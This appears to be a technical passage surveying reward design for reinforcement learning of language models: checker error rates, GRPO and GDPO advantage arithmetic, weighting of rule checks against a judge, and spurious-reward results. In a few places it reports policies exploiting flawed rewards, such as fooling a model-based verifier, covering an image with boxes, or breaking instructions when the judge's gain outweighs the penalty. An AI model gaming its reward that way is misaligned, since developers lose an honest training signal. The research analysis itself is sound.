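| Answer | Same string | No rule for "%" | Deletes "%" | Divides by 100 at "%" |
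|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.5 | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 50% | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| 0.5% | reject | reject | accept | reject |

Deleting the percent sign turns "50%" into 50, which is wrongly rejected, and "0.5%" into 0.5, which is wrongly accepted. Dividing by 100 gives the right verdict in all four rows. But if the question asks what percentage of tosses should land heads and the reference is "50", dividing by 100 wrongly rejects "50%", while deleting the sign correctly accepts it. The right rule depends on the question, which these checkers don't take as input.

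Tolerances involve a similar choice. The decimal 85.71 differs from 600/7 by about five parts in 100,000, so a tolerance of one part in 10,000 accepts it. The same tolerance accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, the off-by-one fault that Gupta and Joshi describe.

Such settings strongly affect which correct answers a checker accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. Two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

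### What a wrong verdict does to the advantage

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. When the reward is 1 or 0 and a share p of the group passes, the GRPO formula simplifies to

A_pass = √((1 − p) / p)  and  A_fail = −√(p / (1 − p))

Apart from a small constant in the denominator, these are the weights that Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, use to analyse false negatives. For eight rollouts of which three are correct, they give:

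| Checker's errors | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | – | −0.77 | – |
| One false negative | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | – |
| One false positive | +1.00 | – | −1.00 | +1.00 |

After a false negative, training lowers the probability of the whole rejected rollout, including the reasoning that led to the right answer. It also reinforces the two accepted rollouts more strongly than it would have without the error, which pushes the policy towards their notation. After a false positive, training reinforces the wrong rollout as much as the correct ones.

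A checker error has the most influence when it gives one answer a different reward from the rest of its group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. If all eight are right and the checker rejects one, that answer gets −2.65. False positives therefore do the most damage per error on questions the policy can't yet solve, and false negatives do the most on questions it has mastered.

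False negatives can also remove a question from training. If the checker rejects all three correct answers in the example, every reward is zero and the group yields no update. Xu and colleagues found that, early in a training run on difficult problems, the checker rejected every rollout for about 50% of prompts, while language models that regraded the answers rejected every rollout for only 35%. Gupta and Joshi report that checker failures tend to cluster within groups, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts, although shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

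### How often answer checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The table below covers answers from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and adds a general science dataset. Recall is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, or 1 − ρ− in Gupta and Joshi's notation.

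| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.98 throughout. The Verl checker relies mainly on string matching, while the other two also interpret LaTeX, which probably explains their higher recall. Even so, the rejected answers included "45°" for a question about an angle where the reference answer was π/4. Recall was lower for answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only those models can solve and that the rules grade badly.

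Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that another checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract describes it as 38% of all responses. The rate among correct answers must be much lower. Xu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of just over 250,000 problems, or about a million answers in total. If all the answers outside the 226,000 were correct and accepted, the 87,000 wrongly rejected ones would make up about 10% of the correct answers. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since some of the answers outside the 226,000 had no boxed answer. This is in line with the recall figures above.

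The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. These examples come from their classification:

| Reference | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| 18.8° | 18.8 |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| 1,3 | 1 and 3 |
| Any odd number of participants | odd |
| 1.27% | 1.3% |

A better parser could handle the first four. The last two depend on how strict the grader is meant to be, since a teacher who asked for two decimal places would mark "1.3%" wrong. So part of the measured error rate comes from using a lenient standard of correctness.

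Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting faulty code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong. When language models wrote tests for another set of coding tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Reference solutions are themselves wrong for about 11% of the problems in HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

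### What the errors cost in training

Researchers have measured the effect on training by comparing runs that differ only in the checker. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Hugging Face checker alone and with a hybrid in which a small language model reviewed every answer the checker rejected. Xu and colleagues did the same with Prime Verifier and TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained to spot false negatives.

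| Training data | Test | Program alone | Program plus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | six maths benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | six maths benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Big-Math | four maths benchmarks | 51.8 | 54.5 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and largest on the science data, where the program had rejected more than half of the correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to verify. The second model adds little overhead, about 6% for TinyV and 26% in the first run of Huang and colleagues. It also brings a risk, because the policy fooled one fine-tuned verifier in their experiments.

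Nearly all of the gain in the last row comes from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions with hard-to-verify answers. The score on that benchmark rose from 58.6 to 68.7, while scores on the other three changed by about one point, and one of them fell. The program was also known to produce false negatives on the training questions. The experiment shows that a better checker helps with answers of this type, but it gives little evidence about mathematics in general.

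False positives in unit tests can inflate the training reward without visibly harming accuracy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, tests that let incorrect code pass raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, so a developer who watched only the reward curve would have overestimated the model's progress.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

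Other researchers add errors to the rewards on purpose, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions. In another experiment, flipping the rewards for 10% of individual rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

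*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory of random checker errors based on J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. When J is above zero, errors slow learning. At zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero the policy learns to be wrong. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. The type of error also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

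*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the claim that this kind of training tolerates errors well. One objection is that a dataset of supposedly wrong labels used in earlier work contained many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the labels in one such dataset were correct, and that training entirely on wrong labels lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points. The other objection is that rule-based checkers are deterministic, so random flips are a poor model of their errors.

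The second objection matters more for rubrics. A checker that always rejects "k < −5" trains the policy to write intervals instead, and the error then stops occurring. This may be why the gap that Xu and colleagues measured between the checker and the regraders narrowed later in training. The policy can't adapt like this if the reference is wrong, or is phrased so oddly that no natural answer matches it. The checker then rejects every correct rollout, however long training continues.

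### Partial credit

An exact match gives the same zero to a near miss and to nonsense. Partial credit separates them. For code, the simplest version is the share of unit tests passed, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use as one of three rewards. Their experiments on tool calls use a more detailed score, adopted from an earlier recipe called ToolRL. It compares the calls in the output with the reference calls and adds three parts:

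- r_name is the number of tool names that the two sets of calls share, divided by the number of different names in both.
- r_param is the same ratio for parameter names, calculated for each reference call and summed.
- r_value is the number of parameters whose values match exactly.

The program pairs the calls in whichever way gives the highest total, then rescales that total to run from −3 to 3:

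R = 6 · (r_name + r_param + r_value) / S_max − 3

S_max is the highest possible total, which is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of parameters in them. If the reference is a single call to a tool named get_price, with venue = "town pool" and ticket = "adult", S_max is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

| Output | Name | Parameter names | Values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
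| ticket = "child" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| ticket left out | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong tool, correct parameters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| No call | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Unlike an exact match, this score lets GRPO reinforce the better of the four failed attempts. But the formula determines how those attempts rank. Calling the wrong tool scores the same as getting one value wrong, even though a call to the wrong tool might fail or do something unintended. The more parameters a call has, the less the tool name affects the score. A call with ten parameters would score 2.5 out of 3 if only the tool name were wrong.

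The range from −3 to 3 has no effect when this is the only reward, because the advantage formula cancels it. It matters once a developer adds another reward, such as the format reward of 0 or 1 in the same experiment. Training with both rewards and ordinary GRPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on a tool-calling benchmark from 17.9% to 30.2%, averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues were comparing ways to normalise several rewards and did not test an all-or-nothing correctness reward, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit.

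### A library of typed checks

A general-purpose comparison has to guess whether "18:15" is a time, a ratio or a piece of text. Yu and colleagues avoid the guess by storing a type with each reference. Their library has six types:

| Type | Reference | Extracted answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Export Volume | export volume | text similarity, from 0 to 1 |
| Expression | 4/6 | 2/3 | mathematical equality, 0 or 1 |
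| Time | 18:15 | 6:15 PM | equality of the parsed times, 0 or 1 |
| List | M-30, M-31, M-31UK | M-30, M-31 | match between lists of text |
| Box | [531, 118, 892, 435] | [529, 119, 890, 433] | overlap, from 0 to 1 |
| Point | [591, 234] | [589, 236] | closeness, from 0 to 1 |

Each type of check has its own settings. The text check can ignore spaces, punctuation or capital letters, and if the rubric lists several acceptable answers, it uses the best score. The time check takes one format for the model's answer and one for the known answer, so it can compare them even when they write the hour differently.

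Boxes and points locate objects in an image, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. The score for a pair of boxes is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, which is about 0.98 for the boxes in the table. If there are several objects, the program finds the best one-to-one pairing of predicted and reference boxes, then divides the total score by the larger of the two box counts. Adding a second box for a single object halves the policy's score to 0.49. Without the division by box count, a policy could cover the image with boxes and be rewarded for whichever one fit.

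The language model that writes the rubrics receives only the types that suit the task, such as box and point for locating objects. The criterion's wording specifies the unit, and the reference contains only the value. This could avoid the percentage problem above: a criterion could ask for the share "as a percentage", with 50 as the reference, and the extractor would have to return the number in that unit. However, the conversion would then depend on a model instead of the program.

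### Spurious Rewards

Even with a good checker, a rising score does not prove that the checker caused the rise. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), scores on standard benchmarks rose substantially even when the rewards were random, depended only on format, or favoured incorrect answers. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones.

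This is surprising because a coin-flip reward has ρ+ = ρ− = 0.5, so J is zero. Good and bad rollouts receive the same advantage on average, and the reward can't teach the policy which answers are right. Researchers have proposed several other sources for the gain:

- **Memorised answers.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen benchmark problems before this training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced marginal and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise suggests that the training switches the model towards retrieving stored answers.
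- **Format.** The small gains that remained on the new problems came from learning the expected answer format, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which credits the explanation to Shao and colleagues. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to how a prompt is formatted, which can shift the baseline from which researchers measure a gain.
- **The update rule.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* also finds that, under random rewards, GRPO's clipping rule mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its choices. Training can therefore alter a model's behaviour without any information from the reward.
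- **Abilities already within reach.** *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of another model, OLMo-2, with random rewards. One version changed more than another although both learned from identical rollouts and rewards. Its explanation is that some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce from the prompt.

These explanations are compatible. Memorisation has the most direct evidence, since the gains largely disappeared on problems the model could not have seen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* objects that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. That gives reason to doubt that the model had memorised the problems used for training, but a contaminated test set is enough to distort the measured gain.

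A before-and-after comparison therefore overestimates the check's contribution. Measuring that contribution requires a control run with the same model, prompts and number of steps but a random or format-only reward. Compared with such a control, correct rewards added about 8 of the 29 points in the Qwen2.5-Math experiment. Results on a second model family and on newly written problems would help rule out memorisation.

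The comparisons between checkers in this section are more reliable than the overall gains. In the DeepScaleR experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rule-based checker, but a random reward might also have produced some of those 14 points. The hybrid checker added another 2.3 points, which are easier to attribute to better grading because both runs used the same model and data. That difference is still small, and it comes from comparing the best checkpoints of two single runs.

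## Checks as terms added to the reward

Many training runs combine checks with a judge or another reward. The simplest method is to multiply each check result by a weight and add the product to the total reward. The weight determines how much a rollout has to gain elsewhere to make up for a failed check.

### The OpenRS equation

Jia and colleagues give rollout o_i for query q the reward

R(q, o_i) = s_i + γ · Σ φ_c(o_i), with the sum running over every check c in V_q

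- s_i is the judge's score, the weighted average of its verdicts on the rollout against the anchor. Like each verdict, it lies between −2 and 2.
- V_q is the set of checks for the query.
- φ_c(o_i) is +1 if the rollout passes check c and −1 if it fails.
- γ is the weight, which is the same for every check.

Suppose a pool notice passes all three of its checks and the judge scores it 0.6. With γ = 0.5, its reward is 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1. If it fails the length check and nothing else changes, its reward is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

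A pass adds γ and a failure subtracts γ, so a violation costs 2γ. If breaking the rule also raises the judge's score by Δs, the reward changes by Δs − 2γ, and the violation pays whenever

Δs > 2γ

With γ = 0.25, for example, a gain of half a point in judged quality offsets a failed check. If adding a paragraph about opening hours takes the notice to 163 words and raises its quality score by 0.6, the policy gains 0.1 by exceeding the limit. Because s can rise by at most 4 points, from −2 to 2, one check can outweigh every possible gain in s only if γ is greater than 2.

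Jia and colleagues call γ a "balancing hyperparameter" and intend it to give hard constraints a significant influence, but they don't report the value they used. Their prompt also instructs the judge to give a score of ±100 when one output breaks a "redline" and the other does not. If four criteria have equal weight and one scores 100 while the others score 0, the average is 25. Unless the training code limits these scores, a γ just above 2 would not outweigh that average.

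The redlines include restrictive instructions such as a word limit, so the judge may penalise a violation that a check has already penalised. The size of this second penalty depends on the anchor. If the anchor violates the same instruction, the two outputs don't differ on that point and the veto doesn't apply.

The published training results don't show how much the checks contributed. The model trained with OpenRS scored 83.0 on IFEval and 59.0 on IFScale, another test of instruction following, compared with 82.3 and 54.8 for a model trained with a reward model. Jia and colleagues don't report a run without the checks or a comparison of different values of γ, so the judge could account for all the improvement.

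### Four rollouts at two weights

The choice of γ can reverse which rollouts in a group the policy learns to favor. In this example, the query has one check, and the two rollouts that fail it have the highest judge scores.

| Rollout | s | Check | Reward, γ = 0.25 | Advantage | Reward, γ = 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | fail | 0.75 | +0.93 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | pass | 0.65 | +0.56 | 0.90 | +1.63 |
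| 3 | −0.2 | pass | 0.05 | −1.67 | 0.30 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0.8 | fail | 0.55 | +0.19 | 0.30 | −0.82 |

At γ = 0.25, rollout 1 ranks first even though it violates the instruction. Both rollouts that violate the instruction have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely. At γ = 0.5, rollout 2 ranks first, and neither of the violating rollouts has a positive advantage.

Rollout 2 overtakes rollout 1 at γ = 0.3, but the compliers' average reward doesn't exceed the violators' until γ is above 0.4. The violators have an average s of 0.9 and the compliers 0.1, so 2γ must exceed the difference of 0.8. At γ = 0.35, a complier ranks first, but the two violators still have the higher average advantage. A developer who looked only at the best rollout in each group could miss this.

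When γ is above 0.6, both rollouts that follow the instruction rank above both of those that violate it. The policy then learns to prefer rollout 3, the worst-written of the four, to rollout 1. A larger γ favors following the instruction over what the judge measures.

### What normalisation does to the weight

Because GRPO normalises rewards within the group, γ doesn't have a fixed effect on the advantage. If all the rollouts in a group pass a check, or all fail it, the check's reward term cancels out, so even a very large γ can't help the policy learn to meet a constraint that none of its rollouts meet.

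At the other extreme, suppose eight rollouts have the same s and one of them fails the check:

mean = s + (7γ − γ)/8 = s + 0.75γ

standard deviation = 2γ · √(7/64) ≈ 0.66γ

A_fail = (−γ − 0.75γ) / 0.66γ ≈ −2.65

γ cancels. Apart from the small constant that some implementations add to the denominator, a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantage as a weight of 10. What matters is the size of γ relative to the spread of the judge's scores. The next table gives the advantage of the failing rollout when its own s is equal to the group average:

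| Standard deviation of s | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 0.1 | −2.26 | −2.53 | −2.64 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | −1.46 | −2.47 |
| 1.0 | −0.43 | −0.83 | −2.11 |

The spread of s can change during training. OpenRS labels a comparison "Same" when the judge's verdicts in the two orders contradict each other. Jia and colleagues report that the share of such comparisons rose from about 30% to 45% by step 70 and then levelled off. If a "Same" comparison gives s = 0, any positive γ is enough for the checks alone to separate those rollouts from the anchor. A fixed γ would then have gained influence as the share of "Same" comparisons rose.

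OpenRS also drops a query from the update when too many of its comparisons are judged "Same". If that filter uses only the judge's verdicts, it will sometimes discard a group in which a check separated the rollouts.

Normalisation also enlarges small random differences. If eight rollouts pass every check and their judge scores differ by a few hundredths, normalisation makes their advantages as large as real differences in quality would. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the variance of GRPO's update for a prompt, and the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. A deterministic check doesn't add this noise, so when judge scores are this close, a failed check may be more informative than the scores.

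### Summing or averaging several checks

OpenRS sums its check results, so the check term can vary more for queries with more checks. Averaging would keep its range constant but make each violation cheaper. With γ = 0.25:

| Number of checks | Sum: cost of one violation | Sum: range of the term | Average: cost of one violation | Average: range of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
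| 3 | 0.50 | −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −2.50 to 2.50 | 0.05 | −0.25 to 0.25 |

If ten checks are summed, their total has a wider range than the judge's score. If they are averaged, a rollout can break one of the ten instructions and still earn a higher reward when its judged quality rises by little more than 0.05. The choice between summing and averaging makes no difference in IF-RLVR, but here it changes how much the checks count relative to the judge.

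Dividing the sum by the square root of the number of checks is a possible compromise. If the results are independent and have similar pass rates, the spread of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so this division keeps the spread roughly constant. One violation among ten checks then lowers the reward by 0.16.

Check results often aren't independent, however. In the opening example, notice D failed all three checks because of one missing brace. Under the sum, it would lose 6γ for that brace, while notice B would lose 2γ for being 13 words over the limit. A shared γ also gives unrelated requirements equal weight, so leaving out the admission price lowers the reward as much as writing one word too many. A developer who thinks the price matters more has to give its check a larger weight.

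### How different results get the same advantage

At γ = 0.5, rollouts 3 and 4 both had a reward of 0.30. One followed the instruction but scored badly with the judge, and the other broke the instruction but scored well, yet GRPO gave them the same advantage. In *BalCapRL*, Apple's system for training image-captioning models, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that if rewards are added before GRPO normalises them, a rollout's advantage depends on its individual rewards only through their sum.

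Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA described a related loss of information in January 2026. In their example, two rollouts are each scored on two pass/fail rewards worth 0 or 1, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. When the totals differ, GRPO gives the higher-scoring rollout the same advantage whether the difference is 1 or 2.

Their alternative is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each reward separately before adding them. For reward k and rollout i:

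1. A_k,i = (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k), calculated within the group
2. A_i = w_1·A_1,i + … + w_n·A_n,i, where the w's are the developer's weights
3. The final advantage is A_i minus the mean of all such values in the batch, divided by their standard deviation.

The last step covers every query in the batch, so it keeps the overall scale stable as the number of rewards grows and preserves differences between groups. These are the advantages in the two-rollout example before that step, with equal weights:

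| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues report 0.7071 and 1.4142 instead of 1 and 2 because they use the other convention for the standard deviation. GRPO favours the right rollout in each of the first three rows, but it doesn't make a larger update when one rollout is better on both rewards.

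GDPO doesn't separate all rollouts that tie on total reward. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that each total 1, with results of (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. This is true of each reward on its own, but the two sets of advantages are opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every rollout. GRPO also gives each of these rollouts an advantage of zero.

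Notices B and C from the opening example also remain tied under GDPO. B failed the length check and C failed the price check, and half of the group passed each of those checks. If a share p of the group passes a check, the gap between a pass and a fail after normalisation is

1 / √(p(1 − p))

This is 2 when half of the rollouts pass and 3.02 when seven out of eight pass. If one check's pass rate were further from 50% than the other's, whichever of B and C failed that check would get the lower advantage.

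If a developer applies GDPO to s and a single check with equal weights, the same formula implies that a violation counts as much as a drop of 1/√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations in s. In the group of four above, s has a standard deviation of 0.46 and half of the rollouts pass, so a violation counts as much as a drop of 0.92 points. This is equivalent to γ = 0.46, and rollout 2 ranks first. In a group where the judge's scores are closer together, the equivalent γ is smaller. GDPO therefore adjusts the balance between judge and check in each group, whereas OpenRS fixes γ in advance.

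### GDPO's results on tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on two pairs of rewards. For tool calling, they combined the ToolRL correctness score with the format reward and averaged the results over five runs. For mathematics, the policy earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. All figures are percentages, and the mathematics rows come from AIME, a difficult competition.

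| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B | accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | over the token limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
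| | over the token limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | over the token limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, equal in one and less accurate in four. On AIME, all the trained models were less accurate than before training, so both methods shortened answers with some loss of correctness.

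For programming tasks, Liu and colleagues combined three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward given only to fully correct code, and a reward for running without errors. Code from models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's code crashed or failed to compile less often on all four benchmarks. On CodeContests, for example, this happened 2.5% of the time with GDPO and 3.9% with GRPO.

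GDPO's lead in tool calling may come partly from a change in weighting. Under GRPO, the correctness score had a range of 6 and the format reward a range of 1. Normalising them separately removes that difference in scale, so the format reward counts for more. The reported comparison has no GRPO run with the two rewards rescaled to match. It includes a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and therefore separates totals of 1 and 2 in the two-rollout example. That version reached 29.3% accuracy on the 1.5B model, but 0% of its outputs had the correct format.

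*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison on a later version of the benchmark. With the 1.5B model, GRPO scored 32.6% and GDPO 33.8%. GRPO with automatically adjusted reward weights scored 33.5%, which suggests that most of GDPO's advantage there came from weighting. With the 3B model, GDPO scored lower than GRPO, 35.6% against 36.3%. Each score is an average of four evaluations of the same model, which doesn't account for differences between training runs, so gaps of about one point are weak evidence either way.

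Other researchers have found separate normalisation useful with different rewards. *LightningRL* (2026) combines correctness with generation speed, and reports that the method substantially reduces the share of rollout pairs with nearly equal advantages. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trains an image generator with a 0/1 checklist reward and a preference reward, which is similar to combining checks with a judge. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both. Some of NVIDIA's runs had failed to converge without the final batch-wide step, and *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains models to design molecules, confirms that this step is important for stable training.

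### An easy reward can dominate at most weights

In the mathematics runs, the policy learned to stay within the token limit long before it learned to solve more problems. The length reward neared its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while the correctness reward fell at first and recovered later. Under GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with the weight on correctness fixed at 1. For the 7B model on AIME, the weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that a policy often maximises a much easier reward regardless of its weight, although the rise at 0.25 shows that a large enough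 reduction has an effect.

Normalisation probably explains part of this. When all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, they get the same correctness reward, and only length separates them. Under GRPO, normalisation then cancels the weight on length, as it cancelled γ in the example with equal judge scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the weights of 0.75 and 0.5 also had little effect under GDPO. GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, so a lower weight still shrinks the length advantage relative to other groups.

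Another likely reason is that the policy can often shorten its answer without making it less accurate. If it can solve a problem equally well in 3,000 tokens, even a small weight on the length reward favours the shorter answer. The size of the weight matters only for problems that need more tokens. Liu and colleagues had more success when they made the length reward conditional on a correct answer, which turns correctness into a gate.

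A reward that looks easy to earn can take a model longer to learn. When He and colleagues trained on tool calls, the correctness score levelled off after 25–30 steps, while the simple pass/fail format reward stayed near zero until then.

### Weights that change during training

*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already reweighted rewards by their variance so that each contributed equally to the update, because GRPO could otherwise improve one objective at the expense of the rest. GDPO's critics object to making the contributions equal. Once the policy has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining variation in that reward may be mostly noise, and normalising each reward separately scales that noise up to match the other rewards.

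He and colleagues illustrate this with four rollouts. One reward has almost converged and varies by only ±0.05, while the other gives the first rollout a clear lead. Normalising each reward separately turns the ±0.05 into ±1.41 and the lead into +1.73. The first rollout ends up with 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32 and the second with 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83, so the second wrongly ranks first. A pass/fail check can't vary by ±0.05, but a check that nearly every rollout passes has a similar effect. If only one rollout in a group of eight fails, it gets −2.65 from the check, however good the rest of it is.

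Two later methods reduce a reward's weight as the policy masters it. SAW, the method of He and colleagues, makes the weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, measured over the whole batch. SA-MRPO, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, uses the remaining room for improvement raised to a chosen power. For a check worth 0 or 1 with pass rate p, the two factors are √((1 − p)/p) and (1 − p) raised to that power. With a power of 0.75, they work out as follows:

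| Pass rate in the batch | GDPO | SAW, before rescaling | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on a 7B reasoning model, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. They repeated the training two or three times for each method and limited test answers to 4,096 tokens.

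| Method | Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9 | 856 |

GDPO was over nine points more accurate than GRPO and gave shorter answers. This supports separate normalisation more strongly than the tool-calling results do. But GDPO still lost considerable accuracy when it shortened the answers, and both methods with changing weights avoided most or all of that loss. The difference between SAW and SA-MRPO is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs.

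These methods reduce the penalty for violating a check once violations become rare, which is a drawback for a rubric. When a check's pass rate reaches 99%, SA-MRPO counts it at 3% of its original weight, so a small gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for failing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method preserves an objective the policy has already learned. In a separate set of 15 comparisons with GDPO, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 but had more overlong answers in 10, though never more than 1.7%.

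A faulty check that rejects some good outputs may never reach a high pass rate, so SA-MRPO would keep the check's weight high even though training the model can't fix the check's errors. Wang and colleagues note more generally that training can't always close the gap to the maximum reward, and their method was sensitive to corrupted rewards.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, change the normalisation instead of the weights. They train a model to talk with a simulated dementia patient, and many rollouts tie at zero on some of the rewards. Under standardisation, one rollout with a higher reward gives all the tied ones a negative advantage, so they replace each reward with its rank in the group, scaled from −1 to 1, and give tied rollouts the middle of the ranks they share.

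With ranking, if one rollout in eight earns the reward, the other seven get −0.14 instead of −0.38 and the successful one gets +1 instead of +2.65, so the penalty and the reward shrink in the same proportion. The more useful effect for a pass/fail check is that, in a group of eight, the gap between a pass and a fail is always 8/7, whether failures are rare or common. Song and colleagues leave safety out of the sum and treat it as a veto because they don't want the policy to trade it against other rewards.

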